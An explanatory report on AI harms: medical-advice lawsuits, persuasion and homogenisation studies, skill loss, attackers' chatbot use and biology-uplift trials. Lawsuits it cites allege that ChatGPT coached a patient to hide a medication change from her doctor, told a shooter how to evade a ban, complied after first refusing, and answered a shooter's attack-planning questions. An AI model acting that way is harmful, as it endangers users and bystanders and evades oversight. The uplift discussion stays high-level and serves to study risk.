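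Other researchers have graded chatbots' answers without testing what people do with them. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". We can't estimate the number of injuries from this, because a reader may ignore a bad answer or, as in the Oxford study, fail to benefit from a good one.

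### Bromide, kratom and epilepsy

A 60-year-old man who was worried about table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide for three months. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that he then arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. He had bromism, a poisoning that was common in the early twentieth century, when people took bromide as a sedative. It is reversible, and he recovered.

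The doctors who reported the case never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked it themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the man got a similar reply, he became ill because he applied a true statement about cleaning products to food.

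Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by citing its service terms, which state that its services aren't meant for diagnosing or treating any condition. Few people read those terms. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. In January 2026 it launched a dedicated service for them, ChatGPT Health, which it says is no substitute for professional care.

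Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT's advice led to deaths. One concerns Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California who died in May 2025 after taking alcohol, the prescription sedative Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents sued a year later. They claim that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs and warned him of the risks, but that after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it began to discuss doses and combinations like a doctor. They also allege that it encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). OpenAI says that the version he used is no longer available, that ChatGPT doesn't replace medical care, and that its safeguards have improved.

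Hours before Nelson died, ChatGPT told him that his mixture of drugs was safe, according to his mother. She told a hearing in September, covered in Asianet Newsable's *'ChatGPT Said It Was Safe'*, that she had read more than 700 of his chat logs and concluded that he was trying to use drugs safely. If so, the case doesn't simply show that chatbots should refuse such questions, because a young man who is going to take drugs anyway could be better off with a blunt and accurate warning about mixing sedatives.

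Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had had epilepsy since she was fourteen, died in February 2026. She had lost her job at Amazon and feared that her seizure medicine was slowing her speech in interviews, so in January she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. Her parents allege in a complaint that the chatbot first recommended medical supervision, then drew up a plan, which no doctor had approved, for stopping the drug altogether. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from a doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it.

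Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* reports that The New York Times reviewed her chat logs and found she had raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. Sometimes the chatbot told her to speak to a medical professional, but often it didn't, even when she described worrying symptoms. Her neurologist told The New York Times that he would never have considered lowering the dose. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill people who take their medicine, although the complaint says the level of the drug in her body was very low. IBTimes UK notes that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

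IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the main argument of a family suing OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less force. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and could have put one on prescription drugs. OpenAI called the woman's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and pointed to the improvements in its newer models, but it had not yet responded in court when the article was published.

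A firm limit would have drawbacks too, since many questions about medicines are harmless and some are urgent. But a narrow rule could stop a chatbot from planning an unsupervised withdrawal from a drug that prevents seizures and still let it explain what the drug does.

Advice can also do harm by persuading someone to delay medical care. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He survived, but if someone died at home after similar advice, there might be no sign of a chatbot's involvement unless a relative checked their phone.

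### The same model in a Nairobi clinic

GPT-4o, the model in the Nelson and Wan cases and one of the three in the Oxford trial, has also helped to improve medical care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a test of AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o, at Penda Health's low-cost clinics in Nairobi. As a clinician filled in a patient's record, the tool checked the entries in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician made every decision, but red meant a possible serious mistake, and the clinician had to look at the explanation before going on.

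The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and randomly assigned some clinicians to have AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues estimate that using it everywhere at Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

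OpenAI helped to run the study, so independent trials would be useful. Patients in the two groups recovered about equally well, and any difference could have been due to chance. We therefore have good evidence of fewer recorded mistakes, but no measurement of lives saved. Correcting tens of thousands of treatment errors a year very likely saves at least one life, but most errors in a primary care clinic concern illnesses that people get over anyway.

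The people using GPT-4o in Nairobi knew which symptoms mattered and could recognise and reject bad advice. The tool could also read what they had written, without needing a well-phrased question. But having a doctor use the chatbot isn't always enough. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, even though the model did very well alone.

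The comparison also depends on what other help a patient can get. Participants in the Oxford trial could use the National Health Service's website and could name a general practitioner as their next step. Somebody who lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic may have only a neighbour's guess as the alternative to a chatbot. Mediocre advice from a model could save lives there, but in a city with good hospitals it could lead to deaths if it persuades people not to go to them.

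### How well can a model persuade?

Bad advice harms the person who asked for it, whereas in mass persuasion somebody else chooses the message and wants many people to believe it.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and figures, or claims that sounded like them. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

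The next experiments compared models with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports on 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or a model for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

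The models' main advantage was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the model write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved.

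False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when a persuader had made more false claims (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and run the models. This is more worrying than the victory over the debaters, because it means that the audience's scepticism is a poor safeguard.

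They tested what people do as well as what they think. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could not detect a remaining effect from human persuaders or any effect on a new decision about donating. None of these experiments involved a dangerous act, and someone who will give a charity 21 pence of unexpected money may not stop taking heart medicine because of a stranger's message.

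### The case against alarm

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already contains far more falsehood than anyone could read, so making it easier to produce needn't mean that people consume more of it. Most people see little misinformation, and a small minority who seek it out see most of it. In their view, its influence is limited by how many people want it and whether it reaches them. More polished text doesn't help much, because people who want to believe a lie will accept a crude one. They also doubted that personalised propaganda would make much difference, since political messages generally have small effects and a campaign still has to reach the right person.

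The later experiments weaken the claim that the effects are small, since a quarter of an hour with a model can shift opinions considerably, at least for a while. But they don't weaken the argument about reach, which Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept. They point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that their conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, since most people won't spend fourteen minutes arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot unless they are paid.

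Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to have such a conversation, and their votes move as much as opinions did in the experiments. If the conversations took place on the eve of the poll, the campaign would gain about a quarter of a percentage point (0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26), which could decide a very close race. If they took place five to ten months earlier, it would gain about 0.04 of a point, which would almost never change the result.

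We can't tell from these experiments whether chatbots changed any election result in 2026, including the American midterms in November. To measure that, researchers would need to choose at random which voters a campaign's chatbot contacts, then compare how those voters and the others voted. Counting fake videos or automated accounts measures supply, and Simon, Altay and Mercier say we learn little from that.

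Even a successful campaign causes deaths only if the winner adopts a policy that kills people and officials carry it out. The death toll could still be large, because a government that abandoned a vaccination programme might cause more deaths than all the chatbot advice in the lawsuits. But so many other causes would contribute that nobody could say how many of those deaths were due to a model.

The sceptics' argument is much weaker for advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain already wants an answer, and the company has already put the chatbot on their phone, so a false answer can reach them without going viral. Demand for such answers can also be strong. Bowen Wan's parents say she went back to ChatGPT with the same worry again and again.

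### Urgency, trust, checking and undoing

False information is most likely to kill when someone has to act soon, trusts the source, has nobody to check the answer with and can't undo what they do next. Each of these conditions removes a chance to stop the mistake.

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot an urgent medical question and 1% of them get a dangerously false answer. Half of those people believe it. A pharmacist, nurse or relative stops nine out of ten of the believers, and the mistake kills one in a hundred of the rest. That makes five deaths:

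1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5

In an invented example, a model's mistakes would cause 50 deaths if nobody checked them, but a pharmacist, nurse or relative catches enough to reduce that to five. Making the model ten times as accurate would save no one if everyone then stopped checking, because there would still be five deaths. Trust could also rise as models improve, which would make people more likely to act on the remaining mistakes.

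The conditions don't all have to hold. The man who ate bromide had three months to ask a doctor, and he lived because the poisoning was reversible. Wan's decision took weeks, which left time for a second opinion, but if the complaint is right, ChatGPT helped her avoid one. A few hours in a dark room may be too long a delay for someone with a brain haemorrhage. A rumour about which road is safe in a wildfire can meet all four conditions for thousands of people at once if the power is out and the official warning hasn't arrived.

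How long a belief lasts matters much less when false information can kill than it does in an election. Five to ten months after people talked with a model, about 85% of the conversation's average effect on their opinions had gone. But a rumour can lead someone to drink methanol even if they believe it for only one evening.

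## What harm does dull, uniform machine text do?

A dull text wastes its reader's time, and researchers can measure that harm by asking people how bored they were. To measure uniformity, they have to compare many texts. A lively story can still closely resemble a thousand others, so language models could make writing more uniform without boring anybody. This narrowing of variety in writing and ideas when many people rely on the same models is called homogenisation.

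### Better stories that are more alike

An early experiment found that stories were less boring and more alike when writers could get ideas from AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. 600 readers, who didn't know which writers had had help, each rated six stories.

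Stories by writers who could get five ideas from the model scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9% higher on usefulness, where usefulness meant roughly how publishable the stories were and how well they suited their audience. Readers also found them slightly less boring, though that result only just reached statistical significance. Most of the benefit went to writers who had done badly on a creativity test beforehand. With the model's ideas, their stories scored about as well as those of the most creative writers.

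To compare the stories, Doshi and Hauser used software to turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then scored how close each story was to the average of the others, on a scale up to 100. Access to one idea from the model moved stories 0.87 points closer to the average, and access to five moved them 0.72 points. These shifts were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unassisted stories. Each writer gained by using the model, but the stories as a set became less varied.

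### Twenty-five models and a river

If different models gave different answers, people could restore variety by using several of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations, with each model answering every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

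A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar any two sensible answers to the same question would be. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say this figure only shows how the scale works. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by pairing answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but less than the original figures suggest.

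We also don't know whether people would be more original than the models. In Schaeffer's own test, 15 newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their answers, a comparison people have made since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid participants online, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Users can get some of the variety back by changing the request. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers with an identifiable idea. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

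### How much of the web do models write?

Detection software can estimate how much text comes from models because model text differs statistically from human text in its choice of words. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector and a second one on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in many languages, and corrected for the detectors' errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published sites. Search Engine Journal reports the search marketing firm Graphite's figure for new articles.

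| Estimate | Text counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Only those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Only those entirely in English | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | 35% |
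| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |

Graphite counts articles that a model mostly wrote, while the other estimates include text that a model edited. Including pages older than ChatGPT also lowers the share. But the 10% and 33% estimates both cover English pages of any age in the same archive, and the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. Visokay's team left out pages with very little text and allowed for machine writing that detectors miss, which may explain part of the gap. The upward trend is more certain than any of the estimated shares. Visokay and colleagues find the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

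Even so, a Europol report's estimate that 90% of online content would be machine-made by 2026 was far too high. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites that estimate alongside Graphite's finding that machine-written articles became as common as human ones in late 2024, after which their share stopped growing. Machine text is also most common where few people are likely to see it. Visokay's team found it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites.

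In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 83% of American adults agreed that individual writing styles were giving way to a generic voice online. The researchers measured no significant loss of stylistic variety, though with only 33 monthly samples they could have missed a modest one. They did find that machine-written sites were more cheerful and 33% more alike in meaning. But similarity rose only from 0.053 to 0.070 on a scale where identical texts score 1, so two machine-written pages picked at random still have very little in common. Models can even add variety. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that machine-written versions of news stories differed in meaning from the human ones, although the machine versions varied less in how far they differed.

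### Why the harm is usually mild

Suppose dull machine text wastes one minute a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. That adds up to nearly 120,000 years every year, as much time as 3,000 people would lose by dying 40 years early. But wasting a minute on dull text is not as bad as losing a minute of life. If it is a hundredth as bad, the total harm is equivalent to 30 deaths. People who doubt that tiny harms to many people can add up to a death will reject even that figure.

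Readers also notice dull text at once and can close the page, reword the request or pick up a book. Nearly everything people wrote before 2022 still exists, and Common Crawl's web archive goes back to 2008.

### Fewer ideas

Uniformity is harder to notice than boredom. Each reader in Doshi and Hauser's experiment saw six stories and mostly liked the AI-assisted ones. The researchers found the loss of variety only when they compared all the stories.

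Uniformity could matter a great deal in work that depends on people trying different things. Suppose 100 laboratories each pursue a different treatment for a disease, and each treatment has a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87%. Now suppose the laboratories all ask a model, which gives them all the same idea, with a 4% chance of working. Each laboratory has doubled its chance of success, but the chance that anybody finds a treatment has fallen from 87% to 4%. With ten different ideas of that quality, it would be 34%.

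The numbers are invented, and real scientists don't all follow one suggestion. The experiments on stories and metaphors didn't measure discoveries, so the claim that uniform ideas lead to lost treatments, and therefore to deaths, is an inference.

Uniform machine text could also make later models more uniform, since developers train new models on text from the web. Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme, future models would write less like people and more like earlier models. Dolezal and colleagues think this mainly threatens the first stage of training, because the later stages mostly use fresh data. They also say it is unclear whether many different models trained on one another's output would deteriorate the way a single model can when trained on its own.

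### Weaker skills

The evidence on lost skill is more direct. In the 2026 trial that Noah Smith cites, Anthropic gave 52 programmers, mostly junior, a task using a Python library they didn't know. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant for the task, and then everyone took a quiz without one. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The assisted group's score was therefore about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as is widely quoted. They fell furthest behind on questions about debugging, which means finding out what is wrong with code and why. They finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance.

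How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while four who had it write everything averaged 39%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that random assignment makes the average difference causal, but the contrast between styles is only descriptive. The better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show how much anyone's skill would suffer over several years.

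Other trials have found mixed effects of AI on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which assistance improved people's work at the time but made them perform worse afterwards without it. The harm was mostly to those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI added about a quarter to what students gained from a study session, and that a smaller benefit remained a week later. Access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could explain around a fifth of the measured gain. Students who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

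### The bored supervisor

Boredom can endanger lives when someone's job is to watch a machine that is nearly always right. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described factories and aircraft where engineers had automated a process because a computer did it better, then left a person to check that the computer was working. She called this job "very boring but very responsible". The operator rarely has to act and so gets out of practice, but when the system fails, the situation is unusual and demands more skill than normal work.

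Bainbridge based her view of attention partly on experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little is happening. This overstates the result a little, because Mackworth's observers still caught most of the jumps. She also noted that making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

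Inattention of this kind has killed at least one person. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators concluded that the driver who was supposed to monitor the car had been looking at her phone. She had the kind of job that Bainbridge described, though no language model was involved.

People who check a model's writing may have a similar job. Suppose a doctor approves 30 machine-drafted notes a day, and one note in 2,000 contains a dangerous mistake, such as a missing allergy. She would get one about every 67 working days, and after three months of sound drafts it would be natural to start skimming. If 100,000 doctors worked this way, they would get 1,500 dangerous notes a day in total. The half-hour limit may not apply to her, since she reads each note when she chooses and knows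 the patient, but the drafts' good record would still encourage her to trust them.

The link between this sort of review and deaths is inferred. Anthropic's trial makes that link more plausible for code, because debugging is the skill a reviewer needs, but it measured what programmers had learned, not whether they let dangerous faults through. Smith's starvation scenario requires a far greater loss of skill than the trial found. In Noahpinion, he compares the scenario to the supply chains that broke down in 2020 because companies had made them more efficient but less robust.

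Bainbridge recommended using automatic alarms for monitoring and giving operators regular practice on the real controls or a simulator. Software also does the monitoring in the Nairobi clinics, where clinicians do the work and AI Consult checks it for mistakes. Bainbridge advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Some operators find ways to practice on their own. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

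## Could a language model help someone kill other people?

Several people have consulted a chatbot before attacking others. Some of their conversations have since become public, so we can compare what the chatbot gave them with what they could have found elsewhere.

### Las Vegas and Florida State University

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old active-duty soldier, set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives and firearms. A search engine would probably have been nearly as useful to him, and as a soldier he had other ways to learn about both subjects.

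The Florida State University case is much better documented. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a student there, of killing two people and wounding five on 17 April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start in October 2026. Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) draws on more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, which the state attorney's office gave to the news site.

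Many of Ikner's messages are about homework, haircuts and his weight. But he had also written about suicide since March 2024, and he repeatedly brought up Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. On the morning of the shooting he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university, how many victims it takes to get into the news, and when the student union was busiest. He also asked how to fire two guns. ChatGPT answered these questions and his last one, about the safety catch on a shotgun, which he asked three minutes before the shooting began.

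The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people who died, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack over several months. OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that it didn't encourage violence, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has also asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

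OpenAI is right that the facts were easy to find. A shotgun's manual explains the safety catch, and a search takes less than a minute. ChatGPT therefore probably added little to what Ikner knew, but it failed to act on a very clear warning. It had received all of his earlier questions that morning, and when he asked about ammunition, it offered to recommend a suitable gun if he explained what the gun was for. A shop assistant who had heard the same questions would surely have stopped answering and called the police.

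### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot dead her mother and her eleven-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting for discussing scenarios involving gun violence, but it didn't tell the police. The company said her activity hadn't met its threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026). She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

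OpenAI has confirmed all of that, but what happened inside the company is in dispute. Lawsuits by survivors and bereaved families allege that a safety team recommended going to the police and that the company's leaders overruled it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the suits' claim that the head of global affairs took part in the decision, and rejected the charge that the people involved don't put safety first. Sam Altman has apologised to the town for not reporting the account.

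A low threshold for calling the police would also cause problems. If a filter flagged one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would flag 12,000 people a week, nearly all of whom would never hurt anyone. That is a good reason not to send every alarm to the police, but it doesn't explain the decision about Van Rootselaar, because employees had already looked at her account and some wanted to report it.

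Most of what we know about the second account comes from one publication, Mother Jones. Its article *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes repeated conversations between June 2025 and the attack about building and using guns. ChatGPT replied "That's super cute" to a photo of an ammunition magazine the shooter had 3D-printed, and later offered to help when it jammed. It refused to give her advice on another gun part, but gave it when she asked again. It also wrote violent fantasies for her and told her how to avoid another ban.

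The reporter says he reviewed material from her chat history and spoke to several people with knowledge of the matter. OpenAI didn't answer his questions. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) pointed out that an earlier article in the series, published in September, didn't disclose its sources. The court documents due for release on 8 December should let others check some of this. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* (2026), the judge said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT replied to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

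Van Rootselaar may have had human help as well. In October the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state. Prosecutors allege that Bryant gave her advice and a little over $100 and agreed to stream the attack online. When her car wouldn't start on the way to the school, Bryant allegedly told her how to fix it, according to CNN's *US resident arrested in connection with Canada's Tumbler Ridge school shooting*. Bryant refused to send her weapons, sometimes tried to talk her out of the plan, and has pleaded not guilty.

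*Who is James Cody Bryant?* in the Hindustan Times reports that, according to FBI agent Mike Harrington, investigators don't know whether she would have gone through with it without Bryant. If they can't tell whether a friend who allegedly talked to her every day made the difference, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT did, though both may have contributed.

### What a chatbot adds to a gun

In Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), specialists who assess threats of violence say that a troubled person can move from violent thoughts towards action far more easily with a chatbot than with ordinary internet use. They mention how quickly a chatbot gives tactical advice and the effect of a companion that seems human. Their view deserves some weight because they have seen such cases themselves, but they have no comparison group of similar people who only had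 Google.

Most murders require little specialist knowledge. Tristan Roberts, an 18-year-old in Wales, asked DeepSeek's chatbot to compare a knife with a hammer before he killed his mother in October 2025. People knew long before computers that both could kill, and school shooters killed people for decades without help from chatbots.

Some sceptics worry too little about the companionship chatbots offer. Attackers often tell somebody beforehand, which is how the police stop many plots. Someone who can discuss murder every evening with a chatbot that never responds with alarm may feel less need to tell a friend, and then nobody hears about the plan unless the company reports it. This is a guess, and Van Rootselaar, at least, messaged Bryant on Discord as well as talking to a chatbot.

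Statistics won't soon settle whether chatbots help people kill. Suppose a country averages 30 mass killings a year. Chance alone could move the yearly count up or down by as much as 11, so if chatbots added six a year, a 20% rise, it would take many years to notice. Counting lawsuits isn't reliable either. James Gates is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, Hindustan Times reports.

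### Five barriers to a biological weapon

A person with a gun can kill only until somebody stops them. A chemical weapon can kill more people, but only those it reaches. An infectious disease can keep spreading after the attacker is dead, so even a small increase in the chance of a successful attack with one would matter.

Besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials and equipment, some of which suppliers won't sell to just anybody, and the manual skill to do delicate work over many weeks without ruining it. The attacker then has to find out whether the product works, which is hard to do in secret, and release it in a way that infects people. Failure at any of these points would stop the attack.

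Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members. It tried several times in the 1990s to attack people with biological agents and, as far as anyone knows, killed none of them. It had more success with a chemical weapon, the nerve gas it released on the Tokyo underground in 1995, which killed 13 people within about a year. In 2001 somebody did kill five Americans by posting anthrax. The FBI concluded that it was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, someone who had already got past most of the barriers in the course of his job. (He died before any trial.)

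To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a would-be attacker has a one-in-five chance of acquiring the knowledge and a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of the other four barriers.

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00002

That is one chance in 50,000. If a model raises the first number to 0.8, the attacker's overall chance is four times as high, but still only one in 12,500. To raise it much further, a model would also have to help with the laboratory work. With a thousand such attackers, though, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from about 2% to about 8%, and with a contagious disease one success might be enough.

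So the useful question is which barriers models lower. Researchers have tested whether models lower two of them, lack of knowledge and lack of laboratory skill, and got quite different results for each.

### Better than virologists on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories that an experienced colleague might be able to diagnose. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

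*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the American developer Reflection, gives a similar expert score of 21.1% on the part of the test without images. Reflection uses the test on its own model but cautions that it measures what a model knows, not whether somebody could carry out an attack from start to finish.

A novice may not be able to use that knowledge. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included all the relevant facts. A beginner whose cell culture has died doesn't know which facts are relevant, and may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The members of the public in the Oxford medical trial had the same trouble.

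Language models can help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them.

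That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is just a faster search engine, since the comparison group had search engines and plenty of time. But nobody in the study had to do any lab work.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would help novices learn the skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience spent four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study used harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous.

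The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without any AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what a company would let the public do with them.

The participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Staff who scored the samples didn't know who had used a model. After a warm-up task with pipettes, the three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. A fifth task, measuring RNA, was separate from this sequence.

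The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had guessed at the result when they planned the trial. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had also been asked to guess at it in a separate survey.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All core tasks: the planners' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
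| All core tasks: the forecasters' estimate | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All core tasks: what happened | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Keeping cells alive: what happened | 68.8% | 55.3% |

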